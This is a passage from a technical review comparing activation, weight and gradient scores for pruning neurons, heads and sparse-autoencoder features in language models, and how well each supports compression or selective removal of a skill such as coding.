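which is the identity with c set to the mean, carried through to the output. Neither score allows for neurons that vary together. If two deleted neurons have identical output columns and rise and fall in step, the average squared change in the output is twice the sum of their separate scores. If they always cancel each other out, it is zero.

FLAP removes feed-forward neurons one at a time and attention neurons in groups, then adds a bias to compensate for their mean activations. It can prune LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, in three to five minutes on one graphics card, without retraining. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.6 to 14.6 with 20 per cent pruning, 17.6 with 30 per cent and 31.8 with 50 per cent. When An and colleagues left out the bias, perplexity was higher, and the difference grew as they pruned more.

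They compared distance from zero with variation by pruning half of LLaMA-7B using a score proportional to rms, plain variance, or variance weighted by column length, and restored the means in every case. When they pruned the same share of every layer, perplexity was 84.8 with the rms-based score, 55.4 with plain variance and 57.6 with weighted variance. When they standardised the scores within each layer and let the method decide how much to prune from each, perplexity was 34.1, 33.3 and 31.8 respectively. In another of their four set-ups, the rms-based score did slightly better than both variance scores. Variance therefore tends to do better when the means are restored, as the identity implies, but the way they divided the pruning among layers affected perplexity more than the choice of statistic.

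Rounding error can corrupt the computed variance of neurons whose mean activation is large compared with its spread, which are the neurons on which the two views disagree. *Everybody Prune Now* (2024) computes FLAP's variance as the average of z² minus the square of the average of z, and describes this as more numerically stable when statistics build up over many passes through the model. But for these neurons, the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If a neuron has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of z² is 25.0025. In 16-bit arithmetic this rounds to 25, and the variance comes out as zero. Berisha and colleagues avoid the problem with Welford's algorithm, which updates the mean and the sum of squared deviations with each new sample.

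### Variance pruning in newer models

FLAP's results on LLaMA do not fully carry over to later models. In *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied FLAP to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. With half the model pruned, perplexity passed 106 in the 7-billion-parameter version and reached 1,362 in the 14-billion version. Their own method, which uses the same score but prunes in several rounds and remeasures the variances after each one, reached perplexities of 24.2 and 23.7 respectively.

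Their explanation is that variation in one layer causes variation in the next. Replacing a neuron's activation with a constant therefore reduces variation in the later neurons it influenced, and some that looked important in the intact model become redundant. The number of rounds made little difference to perplexity at 25 per cent pruning but a large difference at 50 per cent. This fits Pochinkov and Schoots's comparison, where repeated measurement helped only with heavy pruning.

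Wu and colleagues also measure variance on a mixture of encyclopedia text, web pages, code and mathematics, and here the problem of own means returns. If domain k makes up a share α_k of the mixture and the overall mean is μ, the variance of the mixture is

σ² = Σ_k α_k σ_k² + Σ_k α_k (μ_k − μ)²

The paper's formula includes only the first sum, the average of each domain's variance around its own mean. For a neuron with a mean of 2 on one half of the data and 0 on the other, and a standard deviation of 0.1 on both, the formula gives 0.01. The true variance is 1.01, which is also the average squared change from replacing the activation with its overall mean. An engineer who followed the formula would delete the neuron as nearly constant, even though its activation distinguishes the two domains.

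### Keeping performance and removing a skill

These methods show that a network can often work without neurons that hardly vary, as long as their mean activations are restored. Skill removal relies on a different claim, that a network cannot perform a skill without the neurons that vary more on that skill's data than on other data. A neuron may vary a lot on code and still be unnecessary for processing it, because other neurons carry the same information or because later layers barely use the neuron's output.

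The efficiency results even count against a plain ratio of standard deviations. A neuron with a standard deviation of 0.01 on code and 0.001 on general text has a ratio of 10, so it would rank near the top of the list of neurons to prune to remove coding ability. But its variance is tiny on both datasets, so Berisha and colleagues would probably delete it as one of the neurons whose removal would harm the network least. A researcher who replaces activations with their mean could avoid selecting such neurons by also requiring a minimum variance on the forget set.

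Restoring the mean also has a different purpose in the two settings. An engineer wants the pruned network to behave like the original on all the data, so the overall mean is the sensible constant. In skill removal, restoring the forget-set mean would help preserve the skill that the researcher wants to remove. Restoring the retain-set mean preserves the other abilities, while any difference between the two means still affects the network on the forget set.

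The tests in this work also do not measure selective loss. An and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B's average score on seven common-sense benchmarks fell only from 63.3 to 62.1 after 20 per cent pruning, but a model could keep that score and lose much of its ability to write code. Wu and colleagues compared their mixed data with data from a single domain on Qwen2.5-14B. At 25 per cent pruning, both gave the same average accuracy, about 54 per cent. At 50 per cent pruning, the mixture did slightly better, with 37.4 per cent against 35.9. All six of their benchmarks test common-sense reasoning, so the comparison cannot show whether including code in the mixture protected coding ability.

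The two aims also differ in whether recovery through retraining is acceptable. The version of DeiT-Base without the bias correction fell to 26.0 per cent but recovered to 80.6 per cent after ten epochs of training, close to the 81.0 per cent of the corrected version. An engineer compressing a model can disregard a loss that is recovered so quickly, but an attempt to remove a skill would have failed if the skill came back as easily.

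## The view that activation must be weighed by effect on the output

Mean absolute activation and standard deviation both leave out the weights that carry a neuron's activation to the rest of the network. A neuron can have large activations but output weights so small that it contributes little, or small activations and large output weights.

Deleting a neuron with a mean absolute activation of 10 and an output column of length 0.01 changes its feed-forward block's output by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 on average. Deleting another neuron in the same block, with a mean absolute activation of 0.5 and a column of length 4, changes the output by 0.5 × 4 = 2. A ranking by mean absolute activation puts the first neuron far ahead, although deleting it changes the output only a twentieth as much. A ranking by standard deviation has the same flaw because it also ignores the length of the output column.

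Multiplying activations by the size of the weights is the remedy that takes the least compute. A gradient gives a fuller estimate of how much removing a neuron would change the loss, and deleting each neuron in turn measures that change directly.

### Multiplying activation by weight size

Engineers who prune individual weights have often removed the smallest ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why this can go wrong in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Suppose an output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₁ is the smaller weight. If x₁ is usually much larger than x₂, w₁x₁ may still contribute more to y, so removing w₂ would change y less. In large language models, a few features are often about 100 times larger than the rest.

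Their method, Wanda, therefore gives each weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where W_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of tokens. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights leading to each output.

The same idea extends to whole neurons. If the inputs are the activations of a block's neurons, combining the scores in neuron j's output column gives

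√(Σ_i S_ij²) = ‖w_out,j‖ · ‖X_j‖₂ = √N · ‖w_out,j‖ · rms_j

where N is the number of tokens. For a neuron, Wanda's score is thus the root-mean-square activation multiplied by the length of the output column. Sun and colleagues also tried the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value in place of ‖X_j‖₂, but these tended to work less well. That fits the earlier identity, in which rms is the matching statistic for setting activations to zero.

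Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B with Wanda raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 7.26. Ignoring the activations and removing the smallest half of the weights leading to each output raised it to 13.41. This is good evidence for adding activations to a score based on weights, but it does not test adding weights to a score based on activations. The closest test of that is An and colleagues' comparison of weighted and plain variance, which gave mixed results.

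### Column length and the ratio score

In skill removal, column length cancels out of a plain ratio, so the ratio can rank the wrong neuron first. Suppose the first neuron in the opening example averages 10 on code and 1 on general text, while the second averages 0.5 on code and 0.1 on general text. Their ratios are 10 and 5, with or without the column lengths. The researcher would delete the first neuron before the second, although deleting it would change the output on code by only 0.1.

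Column length matters if the constant ε in the score is not negligible. With ε = 0.1, the two neurons' activation-only scores are 10/1.1 = 9.1 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Multiplying every activation by its column length reverses their order, with scores of 0.1/0.11 = 0.9 and 2/0.5 = 4. ε then acts as a soft minimum on how much a neuron must affect the output to rank highly. Subtracting the retain-set effect from the forget-set effect would also favour the second neuron, by 1.6 to 0.09.

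The choice between a ratio and a difference depends on what the researcher wants to limit. Selecting neurons by ratio does the most damage to the skill for each unit of damage elsewhere. But if the aim is to remove the skill by deleting as few neurons as possible, a ratio can select poorly, because a neuron with a high ratio may still have little effect on the skill.

Researchers have used weight-aware scores for more than compression. *ConceptPrune* (2024) adapts Wanda to image-generating diffusion models and prunes "skilled neurons" to change which concepts the models can depict.

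### Scores for a particular task

*SEAP* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses activation statistics from each task to decide which neurons to keep for it. It records the mean, variance and norm of each neuron's activations on seven kinds of task, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Two random samples of prompts from the same task produced similar patterns of strong activation, while tasks with very different aims produced different ones.

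Their general formula allows a score to combine all these statistics with the neuron's weights. They test two versions:

s_F = σ² · ‖w‖₂² and s_W = ‖h‖₂² · ‖w‖₁

where h is the list of the neuron's activations on the task, w is the list of weights that carry them onward, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The first is FLAP's score, computed for one task. The mean enters it only through the variance. The second follows Wanda but squares only the activation term, which gives activations more influence. For example, consider two neurons with a single outgoing weight each. One with an activation norm of 2 and a weight of 1 scores 4, while one with an activation norm of 1 and a weight of 3 scores 3, even though its contribution to the output is larger.

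Pruning 20 per cent of Llama-2-7B lowered its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 67.0 per cent to 65.5 with s_F and 64.7 with s_W. Accuracy fell further, to 62.1 with FLAP and 61.0 with a version of Wanda that prunes whole neurons and heads. The advantage of s_F and s_W may not come entirely from task data, because Liang and colleagues also chose their own distribution of pruning across layers.

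A better test of task-specific selection is to compare it with the general version, which averages the scores over all tasks and prunes the model once. The general version reached 64.8 with s_F and 64.4 with s_W, so choosing neurons separately for each task added less than one percentage point. With half the model pruned, separate selection under s_W added only about two points (55.1 against 53.0). All these figures measure performance on tasks the method tries to preserve. They don't show how much performance on a task would fall if a researcher deleted its highest-scoring neurons.

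### Estimating the change in loss

The length of a neuron's output column shows how far deletion moves the output of one block, but later layers may amplify some movements and ignore others. A gradient takes all of these layers into account. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, estimate the effect of setting an activation z to zero with a first-order Taylor expansion. If C is the loss, then

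C(z = 0) ≈ C(z) − z · ∂C/∂z, so |ΔC| ≈ |z · ∂C/∂z|

The estimate is large only if the activation is large and the loss is sensitive to it.

Unlike column length, the gradient can differ between datasets, so it does not cancel out of the ratio. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 1, and the gradient's size is 0.5 on code and 0.01 on general text. Any ratio of average activation sizes is 1, so the neuron stays, but the gradient-based ratio is 50. Later layers may use the neuron's output when they process code and hardly use it otherwise, and no statistic of the neuron's own activations could reveal this.

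Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value of z · ∂C/∂z for each example before averaging, because in a well-trained network a neuron's gradients are positive about as often as they are negative, and the signed average tends towards zero. They note that if the product is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the average absolute value is s · √(2/π). The score therefore measures how much the neuron's estimated effect on the loss varies, rather than how much its activation varies.

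Taking absolute values also discards whether deleting a neuron raises or lowers the loss. This suits compression, where any large change is a risk. In one experiment, Molchanov and colleagues ranked units by the true change in loss from deleting each one. Removing the units with the smallest absolute change preserved more accuracy than removing those whose deletion lowered the loss most. But when the goal is to remove a skill such as coding, a neuron whose deletion would improve the model's code can get the same score as one whose deletion would make it worse. A researcher would want to check the sign of the change on the forget set before deleting either.

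A first-order estimate can also be badly wrong when the model is confident. Suppose the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, and a single neuron supplies all of m = 5. The estimated change in loss from deleting it is 5/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.03. The actual change is about 0.69, twenty times as much, because the loss curve is nearly flat at m = 5 but gets steeper as m falls to zero. Neurons that support a well-mastered skill could therefore look unimportant. Adding up gradients along the way from zero, as *SIMU* does, addresses this problem but requires more gradient computations.

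### Testing the scores against real deletions

Direct ablation avoids approximation. For each neuron, the researcher deletes it, runs the model on the data, records the change in loss, and restores it. A language model with 200,000 feed-forward neurons would need 200,000 runs over the forget set and as many over the retain set, and the researcher would have to start again after each round of pruning.

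Molchanov and colleagues were able to do this for two image classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They deleted feature maps, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, each of which applies the same detector at every position in an image. VGG-16 has 4,224 of them. The table gives the rank correlation, computed within each layer, between each easily computed score and the absolute change in loss when feature maps were actually deleted. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Birds-200 and Flowers-102 are collections of labelled photographs to which they had adapted the networks.

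| Network and data | Mean activation | Standard deviation | Share above zero | Weight size | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, Flowers-102 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, Birds-200 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, Flowers-102 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

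The gradient-based score comes closest to the real effects in every row. The mean and standard deviation perform similarly throughout, so these results do little to settle the dispute between the two earlier views. Both predict moderately well which feature maps matter in the adapted networks, but they are nearly useless for AlexNet on ImageNet. The weight column refers to the weights that produce a feature map, not those that carry its output onward, so it does not test multiplication by column length.

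Researchers may need to normalize gradient scores before comparing neurons in different layers. For VGG-16 on Birds-200, the correlation across the whole network was 0.14 with raw scores. It rose to 0.73 after Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer.

Sampling error does not appear to explain why scores that take little compute differ from the measured effects of real deletions. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), a later paper on gradient-based scores, measured those effects separately on training and test images, and the two sets had a correlation of about 96 per cent.

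These comparisons are limited as evidence about skill removal because they cover only small convolutional networks and each uses only one dataset. A score that predicts damage well on code and on general text separately could still predict the ratio of the two badly, since errors in both predictions affect the ratio.

### Strong preferences and small effects

Other experiments on image classifiers tested whether class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class than to others, matter more than the rest. The ratio score relies on a similar assumption, with the forget set in place of the class. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that class-selective neurons do not matter more. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a feature map's class selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended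 to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation.

This result is less discouraging for skill removal than it looks, because the correlation concerns a neuron's importance to the network's output in general. A researcher removing a skill wants neurons that matter for one class and little for the others, and such neurons could have low overall importance. Still, the result shows that importance cannot be inferred from selectivity alone.

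*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews several studies that disagree about this finding. One replicated it for single deletions, but when it deleted many units together, it found signs that selectivity helps. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes this benefit as mild. Another study found that deleting units tuned to particular orientations hurt accuracy more than deleting less tuned ones. The review suggests that single-deletion studies can mislead because, if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may do little. Since skill removal deletes many neurons at once, the group results are probably more relevant to it.

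In language models, how often a neuron is active can also be a poor guide to how strongly it activates. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how often feed-forward neurons in Llama-3 8B had outputs above zero on text in different languages. They classed a neuron as language-specific if it was active relatively often in one or two languages and less often in the others. These neurons had the lowest activation probabilities but tended to have large outputs, so keeping only frequently active neurons would remove them.

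Kurz and colleagues measured output as the average absolute size of the neuron's own activation, before multiplication by any output weights. This measure separates how often a neuron fires from how strongly, as in the earlier example of a neuron that fires rarely but strongly. The finding supports using rms or mean absolute activation rather than a simple count of firings. Establishing whether these neurons also have a large effect on the model's predictions would require computing a gradient or deleting them.

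### The case for using activations alone

Those who use activations alone reply that their statistics take little computation and are good enough. Pochinkov and Schoots need only forward passes on one consumer graphics card. They object to the computation required for gradient-based unlearning, citing an estimate that several existing methods need 2 to 9 per cent of the computation of retraining a model, which is a great deal for a large language model. But those figures are for complete unlearning methods, and a gradient-based score on a sample of 100,000 tokens would take far less computation. It would need more memory than forward passes alone, because the program must keep activations for the backward pass.

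Saving computation is a weak reason to avoid weight-aware scores. Wanda uses no gradients, and Sun and colleagues computed its scores for LLaMA-7B in about half a second, not counting the forward pass. It also needs little data. The half-pruned model had a perplexity of 7.66 when the scores were based on a single text sample, compared with 7.26 for the usual 128. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) likewise isolates the mathematical reasoning of language models using only weights and forward passes. Adding column length to Pochinkov and Schoots's procedure would require only one extra number per neuron.

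A better defence is that leaving out column length makes no difference when it cancels out of the ratio. Gradients would change the ranking, but no comparison on the same models and datasets shows how much they would improve selective removal. Pochinkov and Schoots allow that there may be better statistics than the ones they tried, since the choice of statistic made a substantial difference in some of their models.

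### What the scores leave out

Weight-aware scores treat each neuron separately, so they can overstate or understate a neuron's importance. Suppose a later computation depends on min(1, z₁ + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Deleting either neuron leaves the result at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. Activation times column length gives each neuron a high score, even though deleting one alone has no effect. The gradient and single ablation give each a score of zero, which misses the effect of deleting them together. All of these methods can also miss backups, which take over only after a deletion.

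SparseGPT, an earlier method for pruning weights, allows for some interactions. It scores a weight by

W_ij² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]_jj

where X holds the inputs on all tokens, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX record which inputs rise and fall together. If input 2 nearly duplicates input 1, SparseGPT gives a low score to the weight on input 1, because the weight on input 2 can be adjusted to take over its contribution. Sun and colleagues show that dropping λ and the off-diagonal entries leaves the square of Wanda's score.

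The extra terms in SparseGPT's score brought little benefit in moderate pruning. When half of LLaMA-7B's weights were removed and the rest were left unchanged, perplexity was 7.41 with SparseGPT's score and 7.26 with Wanda's. The comparison slightly disadvantages SparseGPT, whose score assumes that the remaining weights will be adjusted. At 70 per cent, adjusting the remaining weights reduced a Wanda-pruned model's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, so interactions between weights matter more in heavier pruning. Even then, SparseGPT considers only inputs to the same layer and would miss a backup elsewhere in the network.

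Preserving each layer's output also does not guarantee that a particular ability survives. When Kurz and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3 8B, with English text as the sample, the model's score on English factual questions fell from 38.3 to 19.4. They suggest that weights with small values or small activations may support reasoning and the recall of knowledge. If so, using only the largest contributions to locate a skill would miss part of it.

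Finally, the scores depend on the text used to compute them, and a model's activations can change as it writes. Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, tested Wanda on two models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They computed the scores on web text and removed two of every four weights. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell from 72.7 to 23.8 per cent for the model based on Qwen and from 71.3 to 5.3 per cent for the one based on Llama. Their method, which selects neurons by activations alone but updates the selection during generation, reached 54.0 and 34.5 per cent respectively.

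Kim and colleagues attribute Wanda's losses to its fixed selection, which cannot adapt as activations change over thousands of tokens. But Wanda also removes individual weights throughout the model, whereas their method removes whole feed-forward neurons and periodically restores the full network. The results therefore cannot show that including weights in a score is unhelpful. They do suggest that researchers looking for the neurons behind a reasoning skill should measure activations while the model is reasoning, not only while it reads finished text.

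## The view that a single neuron is the wrong unit to remove

The scores described so far summarise each neuron with one number per dataset, which makes sense if the neuron has a single function. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input, and the number then averages over different functions.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at closing brackets and French place names, and zero everywhere else. Closing brackets make up 10 per cent of the tokens in a sample of code, and French place names make up 1 per cent of the tokens in general text. The neuron's mean absolute activation is 0.4 on code and 0.04 on general text. Its score is the ratio of the two, 10, so a researcher removing coding ability would delete it. The model may then get worse at French geography, a loss that would barely show in its accuracy on the retain set. Conversely,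 if the second group of tokens made up 10 per cent of general text, the neuron's score would be 1 and the researcher would keep it, however much the model needed it for code.

### Why one neuron can do several jobs

A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. In a simplified picture, each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and neuron k has the activation

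z_k = Σ_i a_i v_ik

where a_i is the strength of feature i in the input and v_ik is that feature's component on the neuron. With more features than neurons, some neurons must carry parts of several features. Deleting neuron k removes its component from all of them. If a feature has length 1 and is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each component is 0.1, and deleting one neuron removes only 1 per cent of the feature's squared length. To remove the whole feature, a researcher would have to delete all 100 neurons, along with everything else they carry.

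Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, list other reasons a neuron may respond to several features. Splitting words into tokens can give one token several meanings, and the random starting weights can place a neuron close to several features even when the network has the capacity to represent them separately. They also found that, in GPT-2, the 30 per cent of neurons most active on positive film reviews and the 30 per cent most active on negative ones had more than 60 per cent of their neurons in common, compared with about 30 per cent for two random lists of the same size. This is weak evidence that single neurons have several functions, because they ranked neurons by mean absolute activation. A neuron with a large activation on all text would appear in both lists even if it had no specific function for either kind of review.

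### Acting on part of a neuron's range

One response is to leave the neuron in place and intervene only when its activation has a value typical of the target concept. Haider and colleagues do this with a method called NeuronLens. Their concepts are mostly labels on text, such as the topic of a news story, and their neurons are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, taken near the end of the network. For each concept, they rank the neurons by mean absolute activation on labelled examples and select the top 30 or 50 per cent. They then calculate each selected neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on the concept, and set its activation to zero only when it lies between

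μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

If the activations follow a normal distribution, this range covers about 98.8 per cent of them. Within a single concept, the distributions were close to normal in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

The table compares this range masking with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. It gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on the target class and on the dataset's other classes. AG-News contains news stories, DBPedia-14 contains encyclopedia entries, and Emotions contains short texts labelled by feeling.

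| Model and dataset | Target, whole neurons | Target, ranges | Others, whole neurons | Others, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking removed the target class about as well as zeroing whole neurons and did less damage to the other classes. In GPT-2, removal was close to selective, but in Llama the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points. General language ability declined less. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8.0 with range masking, and to between 11.6 and 12.8 when whole neurons were removed. In BERT, an older language model, neither method lowered accuracy on the other classes, so removing whole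 neurons does not always harm them.

Overlap between concepts probably explains much of the damage in Llama. If a neuron's activations on two concepts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are two standard deviations apart, the range for the first concept includes 69 per cent of the values for the second. This share falls below 1 per cent only once the means are five standard deviations apart. When Haider and colleagues measured the overlap for Llama on Emotions, it exceeded 75 per cent in 42 per cent of their comparisons between two concepts and was below 25 per cent in only 4 per cent. This seems to contradict their description of the overlap as limited.

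Results on Llama were better for some narrower concepts. One test targeted the opening curly bracket, as distinct from round and square ones. Removing whole neurons lowered accuracy on the curly bracket by 90 points and on the other two brackets by 13. Removing ranges lowered accuracy on the curly bracket by 83 points and raised it on the other two by 1.

The range rule would fail on neurons that fire rarely but strongly. The neuron in the earlier example is at 0 on 99 per cent of the forget set's tokens and at 10 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the range runs from about −2.4 to 2.6. Range masking sets only the activations inside that range to zero, so it would not change the neuron's output on any of these tokens. Many feed-forward neurons in ReLU models have activations distributed more like this neuron's than like a normal distribution.

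Unlike pruning, range masking also requires a check on each activation as the model runs. The skill remains in the weights, and anyone who has them can leave out the check.

### Directions that run through several neurons

A skill may also lie along a direction that combines neurons. Suppose two neurons each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and their values are always equal on code and always opposite on general text. Each neuron's mean absolute activation, root mean square and standard deviation are the same on both datasets, so its score is 1 with any of these statistics. But the sum of the two activations is 2 or −2 on code and always 0 on general text. Removing the direction in which they agree would therefore change only the model's processing of code.

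Attention neurons are easy to replace with such combinations, because no activation function comes between the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. For any invertible matrix R,

W_O W_V = (W_O R⁻¹)(R W_V)

so a head can compute the same output with a different set of neurons. The same change would alter what a feed-forward block computes, because its activation function acts on each neuron separately.

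Pochinkov and Schoots tried this with singular value decomposition, which writes the product of the matrices as

W_O W_V = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular to one another, as are those of V, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers called singular values. They then set

W_V′ = √S Vᵀ and W_O′ = U √S

dropped the directions with a singular value of zero, and adjusted the bias to match. Each new neuron reads from its own direction in the token's vector and writes to its own direction in the output. The change left the model's behaviour intact, as it should. OPT-1.3B's accuracy on code went from 70.457 to 70.456 per cent. But pruning the new neurons was no more selective than pruning the old ones, and possibly slightly less so.

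Pochinkov offered two explanations after his early experiments. One is that the original neurons may already be the right units. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. He suspects that it is therefore hard for training to line vectors up with one another, and that it tends to settle on directions aligned with the neurons. This argument is weak because random directions are just as close to perpendicular after any rotation, so it gives no reason to favour the neurons' axes. He adds that an L1 penalty, which discourages large absolute weights during training, would strongly favour those axes. But as he understands it, models that use a penalty mostly use L2, which is based on squared weights and doesn't change when the axes rotate.

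His other explanation is that singular value decomposition may pick the wrong directions. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two directions gives an equally valid decomposition. If they are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can rotate the directions a long way. So there might be better units than neurons that this method fails to find.

This second explanation is more persuasive, partly because singular value decomposition uses only the weights and takes no account of what distinguishes code from general text. A researcher could instead look for the direction u that maximizes

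(uᵀ C_forget u) / (uᵀ C_retain u)

where C is the average of zzᵀ over a dataset and z is the list of a head's activations. This is the square of the rms ratio, applied to a direction in place of a neuron. With a small constant in the denominator, it would pick out the direction in which the two neurons in the example agree. The failure of singular value decomposition says little about whether this would work.

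### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn useful directions from data. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of features:

h ≈ Σ_j f_j(h) d_j

Here f_j(h) is the activation of feature j, which is usually zero or positive, and d_j is the feature's direction. Training minimizes

‖h − Σ_j f_j(h) d_j‖² + λ Σ_j |f_j(h)|

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero on any one token. The autoencoder usually has many more features than h has coordinates, which gives unrelated meanings a chance to occupy separate features.

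*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) selects features by how often they activate on a forget set of text related to biological weapons and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. The method discards features active on more than a threshold share of retain-set tokens, for example 1 per cent, then takes those active most often on the forget set. Frequency is a better criterion for these features than for attention neurons, because a feature is exactly zero most of the time.

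Filtering features and then ranking them can give a different order from ranking them by ratio. A feature active on 0.1 per cent of forget-set tokens and 0.001 per cent of retain-set tokens has a ratio of 100, but it ranks low after filtering because it is rare on both sets. A feature active on 20 per cent and 0.9 per cent has a ratio of 22 but ranks near the top.

As *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) explains, the 2024 method then sets each selected feature to a fixed negative value, −c, whenever it is active. This changes the activation vector by

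−(f_j(h) + c) · d_j

Setting the feature to zero would correspond to c = 0. A positive c also pushes the vector in the opposite direction, so performance may have dropped because the push disrupted later layers, and the drop need not mean that the model relied on the feature. The push happens in every context where the feature becomes active.

The 2024 paper presents a case study, as a simple proof of concept, in which changing a single biology-related feature produced some unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) selects features in a similar way on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The retain set also comes from biology, but the frequency limit is much stricter, around 0.01 per cent of tokens.

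Other methods use activation statistics to choose features but do not switch those features off. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) divides each feature's mean squared activation on the forget set by that on the retain set, which gives the square of the rms ratio. It selects the features with the highest forget-set values among those above a minimum ratio. This avoids the weakly active features that ranking by ratio alone can put at the top. It then retrains the model rather than clamping features as the model runs, and allows the weights to change only within the space spanned by the selected features' directions.

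*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses features to recognise when a model is producing material from the forget set. It records each feature's activation frequency and maximum activation over the first 64 tokens of a response, then trains a classifier on these numbers. Frequency helps detect a sustained topic, and the maximum captures a brief spike at one telling word. The classifier uses both statistics for many features, so it does not need to reduce each feature to a single importance score.

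Sparse autoencoders do not fully solve the problem of polysemantic units. Haider and colleagues also applied range masking to autoencoder features. This reduced performance on the target about as much as masking whole features did, with smaller losses on other concepts. If each feature had only one meaning, limiting the intervention to a range should have helped little. Haider and colleagues also note that autoencoders take substantial resources to train and can have duplicate, missing or permanently inactive features.

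### Pruning whole attention heads

The case for removing whole attention heads is that the neurons in a head share the same attention weights and so move information between the same tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots tested this idea by scoring each head with the mean or median importance of its neurons. The table gives the largest gap between the accuracy drop on code and the drop on the Pile, in percentage points, over 20 rounds of pruning. Accuracy here excludes the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten guesses.

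| Model | Whole heads | Single attention neurons | Single feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 15.1 | 37.6 | 65.6 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 15.1 | 35.0 | 65.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 18.9 | 37.4 | 38.7 |

Removing whole attention heads worked worst in all three models. Two of the Galactica figures are identical to those for OPT, which may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the result also holds in Pythia.

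Averaging over a head can hide its specialised neurons. Suppose a head has 64 neurons, of which four have an importance of 1 on code and 0.1 on general text, while the other 60 have an importance of 0.5 on both. The four specialised neurons each have a code-to-general ratio of 10, but the ratio of the head's means is only 1.12, and the ratio of its medians is 1.

### Finding heads by disabling them

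Bair, Xu and colleagues had much more success with whole heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). As mentioned earlier, disabling five heads was enough to make performance in mathematics collapse. They disable random groups of heads, measure the model's accuracy each time, and calculate which heads best explain the losses. This method does not consider how active a head is.

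Let Φ_ij be 1 if run i disables head j and 0 if it does not. The method assumes that

y_i = β₀ + Σ_j Φ_ij x_j + error

where y_i is the accuracy in run i, β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model and x_j is the effect of disabling head j. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 100 runs leave far more unknowns than equations. Lasso regression makes the problem manageable by minimizing

(1/2M) Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ Σ_j |x_j|

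where M is the number of runs. The second term drives most of the estimated effects to zero. The heads with the most negative estimates are the ones that the task appears to need.

Suppose the intact model scores 80 per cent. It scores 50 per cent without heads A, B and C, 51 without A, D and E, and 79 without B, D and F. Head A explains almost all of the losses, although no run disabled it alone. This reasoning works only if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

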